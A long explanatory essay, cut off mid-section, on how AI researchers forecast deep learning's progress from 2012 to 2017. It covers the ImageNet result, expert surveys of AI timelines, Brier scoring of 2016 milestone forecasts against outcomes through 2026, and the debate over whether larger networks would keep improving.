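# Why AI researchers misjudged the course of deep learning, 2012–2017

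## Deep learning in 2012 and how its forecasts can be judged

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical parameters to fit data. In 2012 it was one of many methods in artificial intelligence, and most computer vision researchers paid it little attention. By 2017 it was the field's main method. The researchers who developed it in those years left a substantial record of their expectations about whether larger networks would keep improving, whether machines would soon learn without people labelling the data, and how far such systems could get with language and reasoning. Many of those expectations can now be checked against what happened.

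### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones. Each small function, called a unit or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network for recognising photographs, the first layer takes in the pixel values and the last produces a score for each possible category. According to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The network learns these features during training, without engineers designing them.

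The weights are the parameters, and they start out random. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and calculates an error. For each weight it then works out the gradient, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

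Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 0.5. For an input of 2 the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, and the error is half the squared gap, the error is 2. The gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, which is negative, so increasing the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the error drops to 0.72. A real network has millions of weights, and backpropagation finds all their gradients in one pass from the output back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. The computer repeatedly calculates the gradients and adjusts the weights, using small batches of examples, until the error stops falling. Researchers then measure performance on a separate test set, because a network with many parameters can overfit, which means it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

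This is supervised learning, in which people have labelled every example with the right answer. Labels are expensive, and each one carries little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note in *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, or about ten bits for a thousand categories. The photograph contains far more. Unsupervised learning tries to use that information without human labels. In what is now usually called self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and the network has to fill it in. Unsupervised methods helped revive interest in deep networks around 2006, when researchers used them to prepare a network layer by layer before training it on labelled data, but the result that persuaded the field in 2012 used only labelled training.

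### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students assembled and paid online workers to label. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each entry made five guesses for each test image, and the image counted as an error if none matched the correct label.

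The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, came from Geoffrey Hinton and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so that a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in another. It had eight layers of weights, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many small calculations at once. AlexNet's top-five error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

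The Toronto team reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks. One network alone had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks reduced that to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, which the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, lowered the error by about another point. ImageNet's official results list both 16.4%, with the supplied data only, and 15.3%, with the extra images, so histories of the contest give either number. The team would have won even with the single network, which was eight points ahead of the best rival. Of the seven teams that described their methods, only SuperVision (the Toronto team's name in the contest) described a neural network.

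The table shows the winning entries' error rates. Those up to 2013 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, supplied data only | 16.4% |
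| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The 2012 runner-up, at 26.2%, did no better than the previous year's winner, so the older methods seem to have largely stalled. In 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

### Why most of the field had not expected it

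Part of the answer is that most vision researchers thought people who understood the task had to design a vision system carefully by hand. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, the main developer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

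Researchers also had a mathematical worry about training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. They commonly assumed that it would get stuck in a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error but the result is still far from good. LeCun and colleagues write that in practice this is rarely a problem with large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality. Researchers could not have learned this from small networks alone.

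The sceptics had evidence. Neural networks had worked on small problems, and by the late 1990s a system of LeCun's was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States, but results were poor when researchers tried neural networks on larger and more complex images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 trainable parameters, a thousandth as many as AlexNet, although the designs were rather similar. The sceptics were right that neural networks lost to other methods given the networks, datasets and computers of the time, but wrong to conclude that the method itself was inferior.

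ImageNet looked like a failure for a while. Li wrote in her memoir that after two contests with only small gains, it was "time to start wondering if we'd lost" the bet on a huge dataset. She was incredulous when the Toronto entry arrived, because most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact". Her account is better evidence of how researchers saw neural networks than the Toronto team's, because the team had good reason to remember their opponents as blinkered.

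A few people expected the breakthrough. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history for the Computer History Museum, reports that Sutskever believed neural networks would perform better with more data, and that in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. There was public evidence too. Toronto students had set a speech recognition record with a deep network in 2009, and in 2011 a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image recognition contests, though on smaller datasets. These results did not persuade vision researchers. When Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it a turning point, but veterans of the field were still not convinced. They asked whether the method could find objects within images as well as label whole images, and whether other groups could reproduce its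 success. These were fair questions, and within about two years the method had been extended to finding objects and other groups had reproduced its success.

### What happened next

Researchers' forecasts from 2012 to 2017 can be judged against how the field later developed. From 2018 the main progress shifted from images to large language models, which are networks that learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in enormous amounts of text. They use a design called the transformer, and Bengio and colleagues describe their first stage of training as self-supervised. In 2022 OpenAI, which Sutskever had co-founded, brought these models to the general public with the chatbot ChatGPT. As of December 2026, language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, more than a billion people use AI, and AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures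 in mathematics. Methods for making these systems reliably do what people intend are still imperfect.

### Whose forecasts survive

An insider is a researcher who was publishing on machine learning or building machine-learning systems at the time of the forecast. The definition includes Hinton and LeCun as well as the vision researchers who had dismissed neural networks. It excludes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia's programmable GPUs made AlexNet possible, but Huang was not thinking specifically of neural networks when he created the GPUs' software.

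Insiders' expectations are recorded in surveys, papers, talks and online question sessions, all of which have limits. Surveys, above all one of machine-learning researchers in 2016, cover more than the famous researchers and collect dates or probabilities, but respondents answer quickly and do not choose the questions. Papers are dated and carefully worded, but their remarks about the future tend to be a paragraph at the end with no numbers. Talks are less carefully worded and often more revealing. In slides for a public lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, LeCun (2016) considered whether computers would match human intelligence by 2045 and answered that computing power was "not the whole story". Slides do not include what the speaker said around them, though. In online question sessions, researchers replied in writing to questions from the public, and their answers are candid but usually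 brief.

Well-known people are over-represented in all of these sources except the surveys, because they get the invitations and other people keep what they say. The distortion is worse than usual for deep learning, because many of these people were well known for having made a successful bet on neural networks. Muehlhauser (2016), who examined past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found a similar problem in an earlier collection. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series. He thought that searchers with different social contacts might have found a fairly different set. He also suspected that sceptics among the early AI scientists had less reason than optimists to write their views down.

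Remembered predictions are weaker evidence still. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Decades later he recalled that his estimate at the time had been much more cautious, at four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. Since the press report is doubtful and the recollection is unconfirmed, we don't know what Minsky expected in 1970. The same caution applies to Sutskever's early faith in data, which Hsu reported more than a decade after the event. However, Sutskever acted on that faith at a time that is easy to date, since he started the project in 2011, a year before the result.

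### Four ways to be wrong

"Wrong" covers several quite different failures, and a forecaster can commit one of them without the others.

The simplest error is getting the date wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the reigning champion, but in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

An error about method is harder to spot, because the predicted ability does arrive. LeCun and colleagues expected in a 2015 review that systems for understanding sentences and documents would get much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part of the text at a time. The systems did get much better, but the forecast was about recurrent networks, which read a text one element at a time and keep a running summary. The transformer kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. Whether the forecast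 counts as correct depends on what one wanted it for. It would have been useful to a company wondering whether machines would soon handle documents, but it would have given a student choosing a thesis topic the wrong idea about recurrent networks.

Forecasters also make mistakes about the order in which machines will master tasks. Machines beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold an ordinary conversation, although some of the first AI researchers had believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. These mistakes are more informative than a missed date because they usually mean that the forecaster has misjudged what makes a task difficult.

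Finally, moving from a laboratory result to practical use can take a short or a very long time. Speech recognition took about three years, from the record of 2009 to Android phones in 2012. A test score gives little indication of how long this will take. The ImageNet winner of 2015 made fewer mistakes than a trained person on that test set, but this does not show how well it would do on other kinds of photographs or who would be responsible for its errors.

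### Scoring probabilities

Where forecasters gave probabilities, there is a standard way to mark them. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For events that do happen:

- a forecast of 10% costs (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81
- a forecast of 50% costs (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

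A confident forecast thus incurs a large penalty when it is wrong. But if the event does not happen, the penalty for the 10% forecast is only 0.01, while the penalty for the 50% forecast is again 0.25. Forecasting 10% gives a lower average penalty than forecasting 50% as long as such events happen less than 30% of the time.

Calibration is a related but separate matter. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and events given 50% happen about half the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If one of ten events will happen, a forecaster who gives each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, despite having no idea which it will be. A forecaster who gives the right event 100% and the others 0% scores zero.

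Both measures need care with AI. Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others. AI milestones also tend to be reached together. One advance in language models can settle a dozen forecasts at once, so a researcher who failed to foresee it will look wrong a dozen times for a single mistake. Much of what insiders said in these years also has no probability or date attached. LeCun and colleagues, for example, expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term" but gave no number to score, so a reader can judge only whether it happened, by what method, and how long it took.

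## What researchers predicted in 2016 and what happened

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, worked with three colleagues to survey several hundred researchers. Their survey is the best source of numerical forecasts from these years, and 32 of its questions are specific enough to check against what happened. In early 2023 the forecasts looked about right overall, but by the end of 2026 it was clear that the researchers had badly misjudged which tasks would be hard.

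### The survey and its questions

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine-learning research, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI would be no more likely to reply than others. The team also used public information to compare respondents with a sample of those who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but neither seniority nor citations predicted people's forecasts of human-level AI. The sample seems reasonably representative of machine-learning researchers but less so of AI researchers as a whole, which matters for the questions about robots.

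The 32 milestones ranged from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw a random four of them, so only 24 to 52 people considered each task. Respondents forecast when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. These forecasts are hard to score because a task can be feasible even if no one has done it.

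The questions came in two forms. One milestone was for AI to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their median answers were 15, 35 and 55 years. Others estimated the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 5%, 20% and 50%. The median answers therefore put the chance at 50% by 2051 in the first group and by 2066 in the second.

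These figures are the plain medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The published paper gives 33.8 years for the Putnam because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and combined the two forms of the question. The plain medians are easier to check, and people who later scored the predictions used them.

### Forty-five years or 122

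Grace and colleagues also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group was asked instead about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Taken together, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years, by 2138.

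The two forecasts contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than that, but the researchers predicted it would come 77 years later.

Respondents probably gave later dates for full automation because of the questions they had just answered. They had first given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate makes a distant date seem natural. The gap between forecasts for full automation and high-level machine intelligence was even larger when respondents gave probabilities. AI Impacts reports a median chance within 20 years of 10%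 for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation.

Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities had a smaller effect on the forecasts. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot, so the wording could change it a lot. This is plausible, even though 39% of respondents in the same survey reported having thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, and only 33% had thought about it little or very little. Thinking about the question may not be enough to give someone a stable date. Most respondents also believed they did not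 disagree much with the typical AI researcher, although their forecasts differed widely.

People often quote 2061 as the date that AI researchers expected in 2016. It would be just as accurate to quote 2138.

### Two other polls of the period

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked a similar question between November 2012 and May 2013, just as deep learning was breaking through. Its definition was less demanding, since the machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, assuming no major disruption to science. The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

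The 2040 date depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, which mainly attract people who think the field should pursue it. Their median was 2040, while the medians of the three other groups (participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI) were between 2048 and 2050. The most cited authors are the group closest to insiders, but only 29 of them replied. Response rates ranged from 10% in the Greek association to 65% among the Oxford participants, and Müller and Bostrom had organised conferences that two of the groups attended.

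Respondents to the poll also chose which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, and they could pick any number. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. About 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. These last three had together produced the ImageNet result only months earlier, but fewer than half of the experts chose each one.

Grace and colleagues deliberately used a more demanding definition in the 2016 survey, so its later dates do not show that researchers had become more cautious.

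The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, arranged a much shorter poll in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of contribution to the field, and 80 replied. They read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and picked a time when "we" would achieve it:

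- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objected that he had not asked about threats. Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They also pointed out that the result was what the earlier poll implied, since more than half of its respondents had put even human-level machines more than 25 years away.

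The poll's critics were right about its design, because a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance before the year 3000. The poll still shows that these senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. None of them chose the next ten years, and no machine fitted the definition when that period ended in March 2026. It is too early to judge the other answers.

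### How the milestone forecasts scored by 2023

The 32 milestones are a better test because many were due within a few years. Patrick Levermore (2023) assessed them in February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He judged that AI had met 10, and estimated from the researchers' median probabilities that they had expected about nine.

He counted a milestone as due if its date fell within 5.5 years of the survey, since "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work. He then rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had stated. For example, they gave machines a 10% chance of transcribing speech as well as a person within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted the forecast as 10%. Machines met that milestone, so the penalty was 0.81.

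The average Brier score across all 32 milestones is 0.21 in Levermore's corrected version, up from 0.19 in his first. He had changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not yet beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in games. The StarCraft change did not affect the average, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the milestone is met. The whole increase therefore came from one debatable judgement about how well ChatGPT explains games.

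Levermore called the forecasts "fairly good". He also calculated how they would have scored if the researchers' dates had all been earlier or later, or had been shuffled among the tasks. The table compares his results with the scores of forecasts that give every task the same probability.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' medians | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
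| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random, one attempt | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 28% for every task | 0.22 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |

The results for moved dates are good evidence that the researchers were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic about these tasks as a group, at least up to 2023. The comparison in the last row is less favorable to them. Ten of the 32 tasks were successes, or 31%, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.21, without distinguishing between tasks as different as Angry Birds and theorem proving.

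Spreading the researchers' own expected total of nine evenly over the 32 tasks gives each a probability of 28%, which does almost as well as the right figure of 31%, which nobody could have known in 2016. The researchers' opinions about *particular* tasks therefore added almost nothing to the score. Levermore thought his rounding had treated them unfairly, but it hardly matters, since drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead of rounding down gives 0.22.

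Still, the researchers knew something about the order. With the straight-line method, they gave the ten tasks that AI had met an average chance of 37%, and the others 25%. That is why shuffling the dates makes the score worse, although Levermore's single shuffle was unlucky and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Confident misses cancelled out the benefit of what the researchers knew. The worst miss was Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult. They thought it 90% likely that AI would beat the best human players within six years, and it had not.

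Alexander was more impressed and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". In June 2023 he found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only Angry Birds had missed its 90% date. His favourite example was a high-school history essay that would get high grades. The researchers' median forecast for when AI could write one was 2023, the year he judged that it could.

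The 2023 date is less impressive because it comes only from the researchers who named years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of a good essay by 2026 at just 25%, so Alexander would have counted the same event as a surprise if he had looked at their answers. Levermore compared the two forms of the question for ten milestones. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three.

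The count of six early and six late was provisional. The researchers had predicted all six of the early tasks for 2026, exactly ten years away, and nine more tasks had the same date. If AI managed one of those nine before 2026, it counted as early immediately, but a task that AI had not managed could not count as late until 2026.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with almost all the same questions and with respondents who had published at the same two conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). About 740 people took part, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016.

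Alexander found the results much worse. All nine milestones that arrived did so before the median predicted date. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

Some of these tasks had been done before the survey went out. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, including a World Series champion, but the 2022 respondents put the poker milestone in 2027. They also put writing simple Python programs in 2025, although AI had been able to do it since 2021. Respondents may have assumed they would not be asked about something AI had already done, and so read the questions as meaning something harder. But this does not explain their answers about tasks that were still open. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges whom Alexander cites ruled that it met five more milestones, which the median forecasts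 had put four to ten years away.

Similar people answering the same questions did much worse six years later. Alexander's explanation is that they may never have been forecasting dates. He starts from Platt's law, a joke named after Charles Platt, who observed that predictions of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away. Thirty years is near enough to be interesting and far enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Before running their own poll, Müller and Bostrom had noticed that such predictions cluster around 25 years away, no matter when they are made. The overall median in their poll was 27 years away.

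Alexander proposes that people do the same with smaller tasks. They pick a number of years that sounds right for something easy, moderately hard or very hard, and give much the same number when asked again years later. Whether their forecasts look wise then depends on when AI becomes able to do the task. If a researcher always says that AI is six years from writing school essays, the forecast looks prescient when made in 2016 but foolish when repeated in 2022.

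Comparing the dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys tests this idea. The dates would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to a fixed year, and moved six years later if they had kept to a fixed number of years ahead. Alexander found a median shift of three years and concluded that the truth was about halfway between the two.

Hardly any of the predicted dates for individual tasks moved by three years. Twelve moved by five years or more, as expected from the stock-distance idea. The date for poker moved by eight years, even though AI had done the task in the meantime, and it is hard to see what respondents could have learned that would justify this. But the dates for eight tasks moved by exactly one year, from 2026 to 2027, because the median answer for those tasks had dropped from ten years to five.

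Respondents clearly favoured round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five. The most common median had halved, so the respondents had noticed that AI was advancing, but they adjusted their forecasts crudely, from one round number to the next.

For three tasks, however, the 2022 respondents gave much shorter forecasts than those of 2016. The forecast for the Putnam competition fell from 35 years to five, for publishable theorems from 50 to 15, and for a best-selling novel from 30 to 10. People who were repeating stock timescales would not have made these changes. In mathematics, the changes were in the right direction, and the 2022 forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2016.

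Platt's law also doesn't fit the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reports a combined date of 2059, compared with 2061 six years before, so the distance had shrunk from 45 years to 37. In the next survey, in 2023, the date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Stock distances explain the forecasts for moderately hard tasks well, since most people probably had no particular evidence in mind for them, but explain much less about the forecasts for tasks that researchers considered very hard.

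### The milestones in December 2026

By the middle of 2026, the ten years covered by the probability forecasts had also passed. The table gives both kinds of forecast for ten of the tasks. The June 2023 verdicts in the last column are Alexander's, and AI may have met some of the unmet milestones since then.

| Task | Even odds by | Chance by 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | Met in 2021 |
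| High-school history essay with high grades | 2023 | 25% | Met in 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Met in December 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Met in 2026, at least for the proofs |
| New York Times best-selling novel | 2046 | 1% | Not met by June 2023 |
| US Top 40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Not met by June 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2021 | 70% | Late: not met by June 2023 |
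| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Late: not met by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2021 | 55% | Late: not met by June 2023 |
| Robot on two legs beats the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | Not met by June 2023 |

The largest errors are in mathematics. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's system, AxiomProver, took the Putnam exam of December 6, 2025, receiving the problems from an official as each part began. It solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The best student scored 110 points out of 120 and the median student scored 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Each problem is worth ten points,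 so the eight solutions AxiomProver finished in time were worth 80, less than the best student's score. But the milestone has no time limit, and all 12 solutions are worth 120 points, more than any student scored.

A general-purpose language model also solved most of the problems. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 when it could use proof-checking tools. Another system built around Claude proved all 12. The researchers of 2016 had expected to wait until 2051, and those who named years did not expect even a 10% chance until 2031.

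Research mathematics followed within months. In June 2026 the best AI system scored six or seven out of ten on a set of research-level problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics, as Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. This output is surely enough to count as routine. The milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, and there is less evidence of that, since most of these results answered problems that people had already posed. Even so, they came about 40 years before the median predicted date of 2066.

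Researchers gave each of the two mathematical milestones a 5% chance. Both were reached, so each forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. But both milestones depended on language models becoming good at long chains of reasoning, so it is fairer to count the two forecasts as one very large mistake.

Writing and programming milestones were also met earlier than expected, generally by a few years. The Python milestone was met five years early. The essay milestone was met on time according to one form of the survey question and early according to the other. Of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met by early 2023, five involved answering questions in words, writing code or explaining something. The median forecast for four of these had been 2026.

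The researchers were too optimistic about games. They expected AI to win at Angry Birds by 2020 and at StarCraft by 2021, but neither had happened by 2023. Their optimism was understandable, because in March 2016, two months before the survey, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Difficulty may not explain all of the delay. Laboratories moved their money and people to language models, and there is little reward for building the world's best Angry Birds player. The researchers were also predicting what a leading laboratory *could* do if it chose to, but the scorers could count only what somebody had shown in public. In poker, which researchers did pursue, AI succeeded by the predicted date.

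Laundry folding also missed its predicted date. Lack of interest is a less plausible explanation here, because a machine that folds clothes as fast as a shop assistant would have obvious commercial value. The robot race was not forecast until 2026, so an assessment from 2023 does not show whether that forecast was too optimistic.

The predictions about the song and the novel are hard to score. The wording requires a work "good enough" to reach the chart or the best-seller list, but real songs and books also get there through marketing and their makers' fame. A machine might write a good enough novel that never sells, or a bad one that sells as a curiosity. Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026, so the researchers' caution about novels may prove more justified than their caution about theorems.

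There is another pattern, which cuts across these subjects. Five of the 32 milestones restricted how much material or practice the machine could have:

- learn Go from no more games than a top human player has played
- beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of training
- play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes
- recognise a new kind of object from a single labelled picture
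- decipher an unknown language from one document with a translation

In 2023 both Levermore and Alexander judged that AI had met none of the five. Later evidence from games suggests that learning from little practice remained harder than most things language models were doing by then. The Planned Obsolescence post reports that one Claude model finished the game Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, spread over several months. In June a newer Claude model finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours. Even with software built specially to help them, AI agents playing the card game Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. The tasks that AI managed earlier than predicted were mostly ones for which a model could train on enormous quantities of text.

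## Whether larger networks would keep improving

The language models that reached many milestones early owe much of their ability to scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation with largely the same method. Between 2012 and 2017, many good researchers expected the gains from size to run out much sooner. Their reasons were sensible, though experiments had undermined some of them by the end of 2017. The same experiments also gave careful readers reason to doubt that larger networks would keep improving, and none showed what a much larger network could do.

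### Reasons to expect a limit

The oldest reason came from statistics. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, but it often swings wildly between them and so predicts new ones badly. Statistical learning theory puts a limit on how much damage such overfitting can do. In rough form:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty

The penalty grows with the model's capacity and shrinks with more training examples. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a model can fit no matter how they are labeled. Networks with more parameters generally have a higher VC dimension, so they need more examples to get the same guarantee. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training image, which makes the penalty so large that the formula gives no guarantee.

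The usual remedy was regularisation, meaning techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training examples. Weight decay, for example, keeps the weights small, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Researchers who took the theory seriously could still use large networks, but they expected to need more regularisation or more data as the networks grew.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava et al., 2017) pointed out that processors had become more powerful and networks larger every year since AlexNet, but vision researchers were still training on the same million or so labelled ImageNet photographs from around 2011.

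Progress also seemed to depend on new designs. Krizhevsky and colleagues had found that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. The arrangement of the layers evidently mattered much more than the parameter count. Later ImageNet winners each introduced a new design, such as ResNet's extra connections between layers, which made very deep networks easier to train. These networks were usually also deeper than earlier ones, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the size. Anyone who gave most of the credit to the designs would have expected progress to stop when researchers ran out of new ones.

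### What practitioners believed

Many people who trained networks every day worried less than the theory implied they should. The AlexNet team wrote in 2012 that the size of their network was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They said they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This forecast gave no date or number, but the ImageNet results of the next few years were consistent with it.

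LeCun gave similar advice in a May 2014 Reddit question session, collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He recommended making a network bigger until its accuracy stopped rising, then regularising it heavily, then making it bigger still and pretraining it without labels. He liked very large networks partly because they have a great many equally good settings of their weights, which keeps training from getting stuck.

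He called the theoretical limits on error "terrible" and useless in practice, and wrote that sensible people chose between models by testing them on data they had held back. But he warned in the same session that large networks were prone to overfitting. His advice assumes that accuracy will eventually stop rising and that the researcher will then have to do something about it. He listed reasoning and unsupervised learning as the big challenges of the next several years, but not building much larger networks.

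Few AI researchers in 2014 would have denied that larger networks usually performed better. They disagreed about how far the improvement would continue, and whether spending money on larger networks would achieve more than developing new ideas.

### Networks that memorised random labels

In November 2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues, seriously weakened the statistical worry. The researchers trained ordinary image networks on data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. One picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". Because the labels had no relation to the pictures, a network could get the training examples right only by memorising them.

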